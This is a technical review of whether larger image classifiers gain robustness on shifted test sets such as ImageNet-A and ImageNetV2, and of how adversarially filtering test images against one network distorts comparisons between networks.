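On ImageNetV2, one line fits the standard networks almost perfectly. Its $r^2$, the share of the variation in shifted scores that the line accounts for, rounds to 1.00. On ObjectNet, $r^2$ is 0.95. On ImageNet-A, the fit takes two lines, which meet at the ordinary accuracy of ResNet-50. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to the chance level of 0.5%. Among more accurate networks, each extra point of ordinary accuracy comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues call this bend a "knee" and attribute most of it to the use of a ResNet-50 to filter the photographs.

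The bend also appears within the ResNet family. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, ordinary accuracy rises by 6.4 points and the ImageNet-A score reported by Hendrycks and colleagues rises by 1.0, or 0.16 points per point of ordinary accuracy. From ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, ordinary accuracy rises by only 2.2 points but the ImageNet-A score rises by 3.9, or 1.8 points per point of ordinary accuracy, which is eleven times the earlier rate.

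It is still well under 8, partly because the two calculations measure ordinary accuracy on different sets of classes. Taori and colleagues used only the 200 ImageNet-A classes, where good networks already exceed 90% and have few points left to gain, while the ResNet figures use all 1,000 classes. These ResNets are also at the bottom of the steep stretch, where a given step in log-odds adds few points. Doubling the odds takes a network from 2% to about 4%, but it would take one at 50% to 67%. The figure of 8 therefore overstates how much moving to the next size up would improve a network only a little better than ResNet-50.

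On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, networks lose less accuracy at first, but later networks close the gap slowly. On ImageNet-A, networks lose nearly all their accuracy at first, but later networks recover quickly. Taori and colleagues conclude that adversarial filtering doesn't necessarily produce harder distribution shifts and can produce a test that is hard only for the kind of model used to build it.

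They point to a similar case in language. SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense, was also adversarially filtered. When SWAG was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, the language model BERT scored 86%.

### Size and effective robustness on ImageNetV2

Taori and colleagues list each network's effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so we can check the same families on a second natural distribution shift. The last column repeats the ImageNet-A scores from Hendrycks and colleagues.

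| Network | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.76 | +0.46 | 1.15 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.31 | +0.12 | 1.87 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13 | −0.77 | 2.17 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37 | +0.01 | 4.72 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.31 | +0.27 | 6.05 |
| ResNeXt-50 (32×4d) | 77.62 | +0.10 | 4.81 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×4d) | 78.19 | −0.13 | 5.85 |
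| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 79.31 | −0.34 | 10.2 |
| DPN-68 | 75.87 | −0.56 | 3.53 |
| DPN-98 | 79.22 | +0.08 | 9.15 |

Effective robustness does not increase with network size. Among the ResNets it is highest for the smallest network, and among the ResNeXts it falls slightly while the ImageNet-A score doubles. All ten values are within 0.8 points of zero. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 photographs, so sampling error alone is about half a point for a network that classifies 65% of them correctly. Most of these differences could therefore be noise.

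The survey also includes two pairs of networks that differ in width, about which the ImageNet-A comparisons provided little evidence. Wide ResNet-50 has twice as many channels inside each block as ResNet-50. Its ordinary accuracy is 2.3 points higher, and its effective robustness is −0.61, compared with −0.77 for ResNet-50. Widening ResNet-101 in the same way raises ordinary accuracy by 1.5 points and lowers effective robustness from +0.01 to −0.87.

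EfficientNets, which increase depth, width and image resolution together in numbered steps, cover a wider range of accuracy. From B0 to B5, ordinary accuracy rises from 76.5% to 83.1%, while effective robustness stays between −0.79 and +0.17 with no consistent trend. In versions trained with AutoAugment, an automatically chosen set of image distortions, effective robustness tends to rise, from −0.07 at B1 to +0.32 at B7, a gain of 0.4 points while ordinary accuracy rises by 5.6 points.

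A model can therefore improve greatly on ImageNet-A and still have no effective robustness on another natural shift. This is true whether the improvement comes from a larger network or a different training recipe. CutMix more than tripled a ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A, but the CutMix-trained ResNet-50 in the survey has an effective robustness of −1.1 on ImageNetV2. The main exception in the survey was training on larger and more varied datasets, which helped in several cases but not all.

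### Whether the cause of the gain matters

Someone choosing a classifier could reply that if a larger network gives more correct answers on unusual photographs, it doesn't matter whether the reason is "robustness" or general accuracy. Network B in the example above is the better choice on both tests, despite its negative effective robustness.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, accept much of this. They distinguish accuracy on shifted data from the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy, and treat both as legitimate meanings of robustness. When models' ordinary and shifted accuracies fall on a single line, anything that raises ordinary accuracy also raises shifted accuracy, and the best model on the ordinary test is also the best on shifted data. They add that a method that works this way should be compared with other ways of raising ordinary accuracy, since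 it adds no robustness beyond what higher ordinary accuracy brings.

The reply is right about choosing between networks, but it doesn't show that making networks larger removes the need for separate work on robustness. The most accurate network in the survey scores 88.3% on ordinary ImageNet, and a standard network at that level would still probably lose about 8.6 points on ImageNetV2. If accuracy moves only along the line, the loss shrinks slowly, and an application that needs a small gap will need a network with near-perfect ordinary accuracy.

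The reply also gives little support for using ImageNet-A as the measure of progress. Few users will have photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. If their photographs differ from the training set in the way ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet does, a larger network will help, but its accuracy on them will rise by far less than 8 points for each point of ordinary accuracy gained.

### How general the line is

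Miller and colleagues compared accuracy on ordinary and shifted data across more than 3,000 trained models, from neural networks to older methods such as nearest neighbours. They used the probit scale, which converts an accuracy to a position on the normal bell curve and is close to log-odds. On ImageNetV2, a line fitted to 219 models had an $R^2$ of 0.996. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a later reproduction, the $R^2$ was 0.997. For satellite photographs from later years, scored on the region of the world where each model did worst, it was 0.984.

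Their evidence on size is more direct than the earlier survey's because they varied size deliberately. They trained families of models on CIFAR-10 that differed in size, optimisation method and regularisation (settings that discourage a model from memorising its training data). All the families stayed on the same line, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. Changing the length of training or the number of training pictures also moved models along the line but not off it. The same pattern held on several other shifts, including the satellite photographs. A larger model's shifted accuracy was higher by about as much as its ordinary accuracy predicted.

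They also worked out a simple case that produces such a line. Two classes form round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and then pushes them in a random direction. For any linear classifier that does not depend on that direction,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1)$$

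where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, because in many dimensions a random push is almost certain to miss the one direction that the classifier uses. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, an ordinary accuracy of 80% becomes 72%, and 90% becomes 82%. The proof fails if somebody chooses the push after seeing the classifiers, and then the relation can be far from a line. ImageNet-A is closer to this second case, since its makers chose the photographs by looking at a classifier's errors.

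Other shifts also break the pattern. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumours in microscope images of tissue from a hospital absent from the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. Adding plain random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures gave an $R^2$ of only 0.44. With noise that had the same statistical structure as the pictures, $R^2$ rose to 0.93, as their theory had suggested.

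Models with higher ordinary accuracy sometimes have lower shifted accuracy. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten DenseNet-121 networks trained on Camelyon17 from different random seeds. They retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data, using ten new seeds for each number of passes, which gave 1,000 models. Among models built on the same starting network, ordinary and shifted accuracy tended to move in opposite directions as the number of passes changed. A method that pushes models to rely on different features made the trade-off much clearer. The inverse pattern also appeared to some extent on four of five other datasets.

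Their explanation is that some features help on the training distribution but mislead elsewhere. If cows in the training set usually stand on grass, relying on grass raises ordinary accuracy but lowers accuracy on cows at the beach. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identify another cause of an inverse relation, the combination of noisy training data and nuisance features that are irrelevant to the task. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of tools for predicting accuracy under shift, reports that these tools fail on datasets where a misleading feature is strongly tied to the class.

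Teney and colleagues argue that earlier surveys missed inverse patterns because of the models they sampled. When they looked only at their models trained for ten passes and pooled all the starting networks, the downward trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. Different architectures trained in similar ways may rely on much the same features, so a collection of them can look varied and still cover a narrow range of behaviour. This is a fair criticism of a survey built largely from published ImageNet networks. But Teney and colleagues varied seeds, training time and training method and didn't test size, so their results give no reason to think that larger networks do worse under shift. The results do mean that a user can't assume a given shift follows the line without testing a few models on it.

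### Networks trained on different data

Effective robustness also depends on which test is used to measure ordinary accuracy. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs from the web. The YFCC models looked more robust when they predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy from ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when they predicted it from accuracy on held-out YFCC pictures. Each group had low accuracy on the test drawn from the other group's data source, so its predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy was low and easy to beat.

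Shi and colleagues propose predicting shifted accuracy from both home tests at once, with a plane in place of the line:

$$\text{logit}(\beta(x,y)) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b$$

In a comparison of models trained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10 and on mixtures of the two, this cut the ImageNet models' apparent advantage on CIFAR-10.2 from 3.91 points to 0.56. The problem affects claims that extra data brings robustness, but not comparisons between networks of different sizes trained on the same 1.28 million images. Shi and colleagues left ImageNet-A out of their tests because its filtering makes it behave differently.

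*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a study of vision transformers that includes ImageNet-A among its tests, defines effective robustness differently, as accuracy under shift divided by ordinary accuracy. The paper acknowledges that the two definitions can disagree when models differ in ordinary accuracy, and changing a network's size changes its ordinary accuracy. On the invented line above, a network with 80% ordinary accuracy keeps 83% of it under shift, and one with 90% keeps 91%. Both have zero effective robustness in the original sense, but the ratio would make the more accurate network look more robust.

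### Size, date and training recipe

Taori and colleagues mostly collected networks that were already trained, so size varies together with date, block design and training recipe. A trend across the whole collection, such as the steep part of the ImageNet-A curve, could be due to any or all of these differences.

Repeated entries in the survey's list show how much the training recipe matters. One version of ResNet-101 scores 77.4% on ordinary ImageNet, while another scores 76.2%, almost the same as the ResNet-50 in the table. Two versions of ResNet-152 differ by 0.9 points, about the same as the gap between the better one and the better ResNet-101. The effective robustness of four plain ResNet-50s trained on the full ImageNet-1K ranges from −0.77 to +0.31 on ImageNetV2, nearly as wide a range as across the five ResNets of different depths. The dip at ResNet-50 in the table is therefore probably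 due more to one particular set of weights than to the network's depth.

The 204 networks also provide far fewer than 204 independent pieces of evidence. At least 64 are versions of ResNet-50, many of them trained on a single type of image corruption. These help compare interventions but provide almost no evidence about the effect of size. That evidence comes from the few model families with several members and from the deliberate variations that Miller and colleagues made on smaller datasets.

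The newest networks in the survey date from 2020. The survey found that increasing a network's size brings no effective robustness on ImageNetV2. This finding comes from networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, with ordinary accuracy of up to about 85%, and the fitted line is an extrapolation for more accurate networks.

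## What the test images and their selection do to the result

Selecting test images by one network's errors can by itself produce the bend that appears at ResNet-50 in the ImageNet-A scores. Suppose networks A and B each misclassify 100 of 1,000 ordinary images, and 60 of those images are the same. On a test made up only of A's errors, A scores 0% and B scores 40%, although the two networks are equally accurate on the original 1,000 images. A test made up only of B's errors would reverse the scores.

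Now suppose B improves by two points on ordinary images, and A makes only 50 of the errors that remain:

| Case | B's errors in 1,000 ordinary images | Errors that A also makes | B's ordinary accuracy | B's score on A's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B at first | 100 | 60 | 90% | 40% |
| B improved | 80 | 50 | 92% | 50% |
| B merely different | 100 | 50 | 90% | 50% |

A gain of 2 points in ordinary accuracy raises B's filtered score by 10 points. Each of A's errors is one image in 1,000 on the ordinary test but one in 100 on the filtered test, so correcting it counts ten times as much. In the last row, B makes as many errors as at first but repeats fewer of A's, and its filtered score also rises by 10 points. In general,

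$$\text{filtered accuracy of } B = 1 - P(B \text{ wrong} \mid A \text{ wrong})$$

so a network can score higher by being more accurate or by making different mistakes.

The filtered test also omits every image that A classifies correctly. At first, B makes 40 errors on these images, but none of them lower its score. If a larger network lost an ability that ResNet-50 has, its ImageNet-A score would not fall. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) makes the same criticism of language tests, saying that filtering can remove skills from a test that the task requires, because the filtering model already has them, and tends to make the test less varied.

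### How many of ResNet-50's errors other networks repeat

The ResNet-50 in the table from Hendrycks and colleagues was newly trained, because the networks used to filter the photographs would score close to zero. It scores 2.17%, classifying about 163 photographs correctly and misclassifying almost 98% of the set. If the filter had mostly selected errors peculiar to one training run, the new network would have avoided many more of them. Such errors were already unlikely to be selected, because two networks had to misclassify every photograph.

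Changing the training recipe affects the score much more than retraining with the same recipe. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested two ResNet-50s from a standard software library. The older one scored 0.21% on ImageNet-A. The newer one, trained with heavy data augmentation, scored 16.62%, almost three times the 6.05% of the deeper ResNet-152. Heavy augmentation usually raises ordinary accuracy too, so this gain probably comes partly from better recognition and partly from the newer model making different errors.

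The same study also tested ViT-B/32, a vision transformer that scores 75.75% on ordinary ImageNet, the same as the older ResNet-50. On ImageNet-A the transformer scores 9.64%, about 7.5 points more than the newly trained ResNet-50. That lead is nearly twice what ResNet-152 gains over ResNet-50, and it comes with no advantage in ordinary accuracy. On ObjectNet, whose makers did not use a model to filter the images, the transformer does worse, at 30.89% against 36.18%. But it does better on sketches and artistic renditions, so its lead on ImageNet-A may not be due entirely to the filter.

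The filter can even make a smaller network score higher than a larger one. ResNet-18 scores 1.37% on ImageNet-A, while the older ResNet-50 scores 0.21%. AlexNet also scores higher than that ResNet-50, at 1.75%, although its ordinary accuracy is almost 20 points lower than ResNet-50's.

Going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 nearly triples the score on ImageNet-A, mainly because ResNet-50's score is so low. The larger network reduces errors by only 4% on ImageNet-A, compared with about 9% on ordinary ImageNet. If it had corrected ResNet-50's errors evenly, the reduction on ImageNet-A would have been at least as large as on ordinary ImageNet. The errors on ImageNet-A are therefore harder for ResNet-152 to correct than ResNet-50's typical errors.

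### Which errors extra capacity could fix

Hendrycks and colleagues describe several kinds of error that networks make on ImageNet-A. Some come from colour and texture, as when a network labelled a dragonfly a banana, presumably because of a yellow shovel nearby. Others come from the background. Nails often appear on wood in the training pictures, and hummingbird feeders often appear with hummingbirds, so a network can learn to treat the surroundings as evidence for the class.

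Networks also overgeneralise shapes. Thick crossing bars often lead to the answer "rocking chair", many thin lines to "harvestman" (a long-legged relative of spiders), and shadows on the ground to "sundial". Predictions can change sharply between nearly identical pictures. As an alligator swam through a video, a network's answers changed between unrelated classes, and it classified other pictures of the same animal as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. A smaller share of the photographs has natural distortions such as fog or poor focus.

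Extra capacity might help with distortions, since earlier work cited by Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger networks handle artificially corrupted images better. It might also help with shapes, because a deeper network can combine evidence from a wider area and so could check for a seat as well as bars before labeling an image "rocking chair".

Making a network larger is less likely to fix errors caused by the background. Wood predicts nails in ImageNet, and a larger network trained on the same pictures can learn that association just as well. Some errors come from the list of classes. ImageNet-A has no class for ordinary cars or vans, so networks often label them limousines, and a larger network would still lack the correct class.

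Some evidence on texture comes from object detectors, which draw a box around each object as well as naming it. Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Adversarial Objects*, swapped random patches inside the boxes predicted by EfficientDet-D7, a large detector. Its confidence fell only modestly, even when the object's overall shape was barely recognisable. In a separate test, they replaced the background around objects, and another detector's confidence changed little. These detectors learned from pictures with boxes marked on them, which may have taught them to ignore the surroundings, but they still relied on texture.

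### Background and object size

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, argue that large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds are an important reason why ImageNet-A is difficult. They tested a ResNeXt-50 on 100 random ImageNet-A photographs, and it got 6 right. They also used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influence an answer. In about 70% of the errors, the highlighted region did not overlap the object. Taesiri and colleagues also found that ImageNet-A is more cluttered than ordinary ImageNet. A detector that looks for 1,203 kinds of object found more per picture in ImageNet-A.

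Li and colleagues then turned classifiers into detectors. They trained the detectors on four fifths of a set of 110,664 ImageNet pictures with bounding boxes, held out the rest for validation, and took the most confident detection in each test photograph as the answer. At an input size of 800×600 pixels, a ResNeXt-101 (32×4d) scored 7.43% as a plain classifier and 22.31% as part of a detector. Some of this gain may come from training the detector on only the 200 ImageNet-A classes.

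Squeeze-and-Excitation, the channel reweighting that helped in the earlier comparisons, raised the plain classifier's accuracy from 7.43% to 15.32% but left the detector's almost unchanged, at 22.17%. Li and colleagues suggest that channel reweighting and detection both reduce the influence of the background, so combining them adds little.

In a more direct test, ten volunteers cropped the objects out of the photographs by hand. The networks then classified the crops without any further training:

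| Network | Original ImageNet-A (%) | Cropped objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (older weights) | 0.00 | 25.17 |
| ResNeXt-50 (32×4d) | 4.81 | 29.42 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×4d) | 5.85 | 34.80 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×4d) + Squeeze-and-Excitation | 14.17 | 38.03 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09 | 49.29 |

The ResNet-50 result overstates the effect of cropping, because the filter selected photographs on which that network scored zero, so almost any change would raise its score. The two plain ResNeXts, which differ only in depth, are a better guide. The extra layers add 1.04 points on the original photographs and 5.38 on the cropped ones.

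Odds give a fairer comparison because accuracy differs so much between the originals and the crops. The deeper network's odds of a correct answer are 1.23 times the smaller one's on the originals and 1.28 times on the crops. The benefit of the extra layers didn't shrink when the volunteers removed the backgrounds, as it should have if the layers helped mainly by making the network better at ignoring backgrounds. This suggests that in this pair of networks, depth improved recognition of the object itself.

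Cropping also makes the object larger, because the network stretches every crop to its usual input size. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues kept each object at roughly its original size in pixels and removed only the surroundings. ResNet-50 then scored 16.94%, so about two-thirds of the rise to 25.17% occurred without enlarging the object. Doubling the input size for these crops gave 27.03%.

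Enlarging the input helps small objects most. In 41% of the cropped photographs, the longer side of the object covers no more than a quarter of the frame. For objects covering between a sixteenth and an eighth of the frame, doubling the input size raised accuracy from 7.60% to 27.53%. For objects covering more than half the frame, it raised accuracy only from 11.92% to 13.83%. These larger objects have little background around them but are still hard to recognise, so clutter and small size explain only part of the difficulty.

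### Zooming without retraining

Taesiri and colleagues tested how much reframing the images could improve accuracy without changing the network. They resized each picture to 36 scales and cropped it at nine positions, which gave 324 versions. They counted a picture as correct if the network classified any version correctly. By this standard, the older ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 0.21% to 66.68%.

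That figure is weak evidence of recognition, because a network gets 324 chances to name one of 200 classes. Taesiri and colleagues put the random baseline at 100%, and even independent random guesses would solve about 80% of the pictures. With only 36 versions, the random baseline is 18% and ResNet-50 reaches 55.68%. This result is better evidence that framing matters, but it is still optimistic because the researchers chose the 36 versions by checking which ones worked on the test pictures.

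A simpler method, which needs no knowledge of the right answer, is to enlarge each photograph and crop its centre. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58%. The objects in ImageNet-A tend to be near the middle. When Taesiri and colleagues compared the nine crop positions, the centre beat the worst position by about 25 points on ImageNet-A, but by only a few points on ordinary ImageNet. They warn that a network could improve on ImageNet-A by learning to zoom in on the centre, without getting better at recognising objects in unusual forms.

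They also ran networks on many zoomed-in crops of each image and took the most confident prediction. This raised the ImageNet-A scores of five ImageNet-trained networks by 2.9 to 15.9 points, though it lowered their accuracy on ordinary pictures by 1.0 to 2.5 points. Using zoomed-in crops can therefore improve a network's ImageNet-A score more than tripling its depth.

Zooming also puts the larger network back ahead. With this method, ResNet-50 scores 16.11% and ResNet-18 scores 11.68%, whereas ResNet-18 scores higher on the original framing. With the best of 36 versions, ResNet-50 scores 55.68% and ResNet-18 scores 47.48%. ResNet-50's larger size seems to help on these photographs, but the advantage doesn't show at the usual framing because the filter keeps only pictures that ResNet-50 gets wrong there.

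### Input resolution

Resolution can't explain the gains within the ResNet and ResNeXt families, because those networks all take images 224 pixels across. In families such as EfficientNet, resolution increases along with depth and width, so its effect is harder to separate from theirs. Taesiri and colleagues report a score of 7.01% for EfficientNet-B0 with 224-pixel images, and Li and colleagues report 38.09% for EfficientNet-B7 with 600-pixel images. The larger network was also trained with AutoAugment, so the 31-point difference reflects changes in training as well as in network size and resolution.

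Li and colleagues tested resolution separately by training four networks for ten more epochs (passes through the training data) with 800×600 images, which contain almost ten times as many pixels. ImageNet-A accuracy rose by 1.1 to 3.9 points. ResNet-50 gained the most, but it started from the weights that score zero on this test, and retraining alone would probably have recovered some accuracy. The other three networks gained at most 1.6 points.

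The redesigned ResNets discussed earlier gained 6.5 to 10.5 points from a much smaller increase in resolution, so the benefit of higher resolution depends on the network. In either case, a large network's score with large input images overstates how much its extra parameters contribute.

### Label quality

Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%, so its labels are mostly correct. In the cropping experiment, the closest thing to an independent audit, the volunteers removed 127 of the 7,500 photographs (1.7%) because they couldn't find the labelled object or saw objects from several classes. One picture labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance, and one labelled "pretzel" showed other food.

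The true share of bad labels may be higher, since the volunteers already knew each label and were looking for an object to crop, not checking the label. But even several times as many bad labels would explain little of ResNet-152's 94% error rate on the set. Label errors will matter more for networks that approach human accuracy.

Li and colleagues also built a cleaner set, ImageNet-A-Plus, with 3,286 images. They removed photographs with very small objects, filtered the crops against ResNet-50 again, and trimmed the backgrounds so that objects filled about as much of the frame as in ordinary ImageNet. EfficientNet-B7 scored 36.33% on this set, compared with 28.61% on the original versions of the same photographs. A version trained with AdvProp, which adds computed adversarial examples to the training set, scored 49.57%, up from 35.48% on the originals.

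For comparison, four people trained on three images of each class. The two who reached 90% on ordinary ImageNet images scored 79.5% and 76.7% on 600 images from ImageNet-A-Plus. At least one of them was right on 92% of those 600 images. The networks' low scores therefore reflect a real weakness, although some of the images are hard for people too.

### Filtering against other models

Language research offers more evidence on how the choice of filter affects results. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four language test sets with 18 models. For each model, they trained many weak classifiers on its internal features, removed the test examples that these classifiers usually got right, and repeated the process. They then tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining examples.

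Stronger filters produced harder tests for almost every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full version of MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and all the scores were within about ten points of each other. When scores are that close, a few examples can change the rankings, and the rankings did vary widely with the choice of filter. Scores dropped more for models built from the same pretrained network as the filter. Filtering also kept a disproportionate number of examples whose labels human annotators disagreed about.

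A filtered test can also become obsolete quickly, as SWAG did when BERT matched human performance within two months. The same research group then built HellaSwag with stronger filtering models. ImageNet-A has lasted longer. Hendrycks and colleagues defend it by noting that errors on it transfer to networks that weren't used to select its images, including DenseNet-121 and the DeiT transformers. In language, by contrast, they say BERT's errors do not reliably transfer to GPT-1, an earlier language model. They also argue that the naturally distorted photographs are difficult in themselves, so a network can't solve the set just by making different errors from ResNet-50.

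The defence is convincing about how hard the photographs are, since AlexNet gets 98% of them wrong despite having a very different design from ResNet-50. But comparisons between networks can be distorted even when errors transfer widely, because a network that repeats 90% of ResNet-50's errors will score far above one that repeats 98%.

To build *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau and colleagues filtered a large public image collection with EfficientDet-D7, the largest network in its family, and kept pictures on which it made a confident mistake. After human checks, 7,934 remained. They scored detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which averages a precision-recall score like AUPR over the object classes. COCO is the standard test for these detectors.

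| Detector | Parameters (millions) | COCO validation mAP | mAP on filtered set |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D2 | 8.1 | 43.5 | 12.8 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 21 | 49.3 | 15.0 |
| EfficientDet-D7 | 52 | 53.4 | 13.6 |

Accuracy on the ordinary test rises with model size, but on the filtered set it rises from D2 to D4 and then falls at D7, the model used for filtering. Lau and colleagues conclude that training a more accurate detector is not enough for robustness, but their filter would probably have lowered D7's score anyway. ImageNet-A has the opposite problem, because its filter is one of the smaller networks in the comparison, which exaggerates the gains of the larger ones.

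Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard from 10,980 images, each of which CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified in all 324 zoomed versions. The images come from ImageNet-A and six other ImageNet-related sets. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned pictures from the internet, is much stronger than the older ResNet-50. It scores 71.28% on ImageNet-A, where ResNet-50 scores 0.21%. On ImageNet-Hard, CLIP scores 1.86% and ResNet-50 scores 14.74%.

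Filtering with a stronger model also tends to produce a test set with a larger share of wrong labels. Suppose 1% of the images in a pool are mislabeled, and every model is marked wrong on them. If the filter keeps only the images its model gets wrong, mislabeled images make up 5% of the filtered set when that model misclassifies 20% of the pool, and 20% when a better model misclassifies only 5%. Taesiri and colleagues removed thousands of doubtful images from ImageNet-Hard and still estimate that 14.7% of the remaining labels are wrong.

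Larger networks also do better on ImageNet-Hard. ResNet-18 scores 10.86% and ResNet-50 scores 14.74%. ResNet-50 networks helped select the images that come from ImageNet-A, but at most about 116 of these remain, because CLIP solved 98.45% of that set with zooming. EfficientNet-B7 scores 23.20% with 600-pixel images, compared with 16.57% for B0 with 224-pixel images. Taesiri and colleagues note that networks with higher input resolution tend to do better, but the two EfficientNets differ in both size and resolution. Two versions of CLIP that differ only in resolution score almost the same, 1.86% at 224 pixels and 2.02% at 336. However, both are closely related to the CLIP model used to filter the images, which would hold their scores down.

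Four models from OpenCLIP, a family of openly released models similar to CLIP, were trained on the same captioned pictures and divide images into patches of the same size. From smallest to largest, they score 10.13%, 13.01%, 14.03% and 15.93% on ImageNet-Hard. The smallest has the same design as the filter, which may lower its score and exaggerate the benefit of size. Another model of the smallest size, trained on a different collection, scores 15.60%, so changing the training data raised the score almost as much as moving to the largest model.

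## Larger networks trained on much more data

Almost every network in the size comparisons so far was trained on the 1.28 million images in ImageNet-1K. Some much larger networks have since scored far higher on ImageNet-A, but they were also trained on many more images, so their scores reflect both size and data. Researchers can separate these effects by training the same network on different amounts of data, and by training networks of different sizes on the same large dataset.

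### One network and more data

Hendrycks and colleagues made the first kind of comparison with ResNet-50. They pre-trained it, meaning they trained it on another dataset before ImageNet-1K. With pre-training on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images in about 21,000 classes, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 2.17% to 11.41% and AUPR on ImageNet-O from 16.20% to 21.86%.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat the gain on ImageNet-O as less significant because its photographs overlap with ImageNet-21K. The photographs in ImageNet-A come from other websites, so the gain there isn't subject to the same built-in overlap.

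Pre-training on ImageNet-21K added 9.24 points of accuracy, while tripling the depth to get ResNet-152 added only 3.88. But ImageNet-21K has about eleven times as many images as ImageNet-1K, while ResNet-152 has only 2.4 times as many parameters as ResNet-50. The gain was about 2.7 points for each doubling of the data and 3.1 for each doubling of the parameters, so at this scale neither is clearly more effective.

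Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that some changes in architecture can improve robustness far more than training on ten times as much labelled data. However, their best convolutional example, Res2Net-152, gains more from the design of its blocks than from its size.

The kind of data also matters. Hendrycks and colleagues pre-trained another ResNet-50 on Places365, a large collection of scene photographs. Earlier research had found that networks trained on scenes develop more internal detectors for objects and fewer for textures, which suggested that they might make different errors. But after further training on ImageNet-1K, this network scored 1.56% on ImageNet-A and 14.88% on ImageNet-O, both slightly worse than without the Places365 pre-training.

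### A billion Instagram pictures

Orhan's *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* separates the effects of data and width most clearly. It tests five versions of ResNeXt-101, all with 101 layers and 32 groups. One was trained only on ImageNet-1K. Facebook trained the other four on about a billion Instagram pictures, using their tags as rough labels, and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet-1K. The narrowest of these four has the same design as the ImageNet-trained network, so any difference in robustness between the two comes from training. The other three are wider, with up to 829 million parameters, compared with 88 million for the narrowest.

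| Channels per group | Training data | Ordinary accuracy (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | ImageNet-A log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | ImageNet-1K | 79.3 | 10.2 | −2.18 |
| 8 | Instagram, then ImageNet-1K | 82.2 | 45.4 | −0.18 |
| 16 | Instagram, then ImageNet-1K | 84.2 | 53.1 | +0.12 |
| 32 | Instagram, then ImageNet-1K | 85.1 | 58.1 | +0.33 |
| 48 | Instagram, then ImageNet-1K | 85.4 | 61.0 | +0.45 |

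Training on the Instagram pictures raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by 35.2 percentage points, and widening the network then added another 15.6, for a total rise from 10.2% to 61.0%. The data multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 7.3, and the extra width multiplied them by 1.9. By either measure, the data accounts for most of the improvement.

The data step contributed more in total than the width step because Facebook increased the data far more than the parameters. A billion pictures is about 780 times the size of ImageNet-1K, or 9.6 doublings, while the parameters doubled only 3.2 times. On average, each doubling of the data added about 0.21 to the log-odds, and each doubling of the parameters about 0.20. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) gives the size of the Instagram collection as 3.5 billion pictures, which would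 lower the figure for data to 0.17.

The gains from width shrank at each step, which these averages don't show. The first doubling of width added 0.31 to the log-odds, the second added 0.20, and the last step, from 32 to 48 channels, added 0.12. That last gain, 2.9 points, is still more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to sampling error. Orhan's series has only two amounts of data, too few to draw a comparable curve, so most of the gain from data might have come from the first hundred million pictures.

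The Instagram pictures raised accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 points, and widening the network raised it by 3.2. On ImageNet-A, however, widening helped less than half as much as the Instagram pictures did. The extra data therefore seems to have improved something that ordinary accuracy doesn't measure. The survey by Taori and colleagues is consistent with this, as it found about 1.5 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2 for several Instagram-trained ResNeXts.

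Training on more images doesn't always increase effective robustness. Taori and colleagues found none in a ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 300 million images, but found 2.1 points in a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes. When they trained networks on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet-1K, or on as few as 125 of its classes, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 didn't change. They suggest that the variety or quality of the labels may matter, or that extra data helps only once a network is close to its limit on ordinary images. Their experiments don't directly test either explanation.

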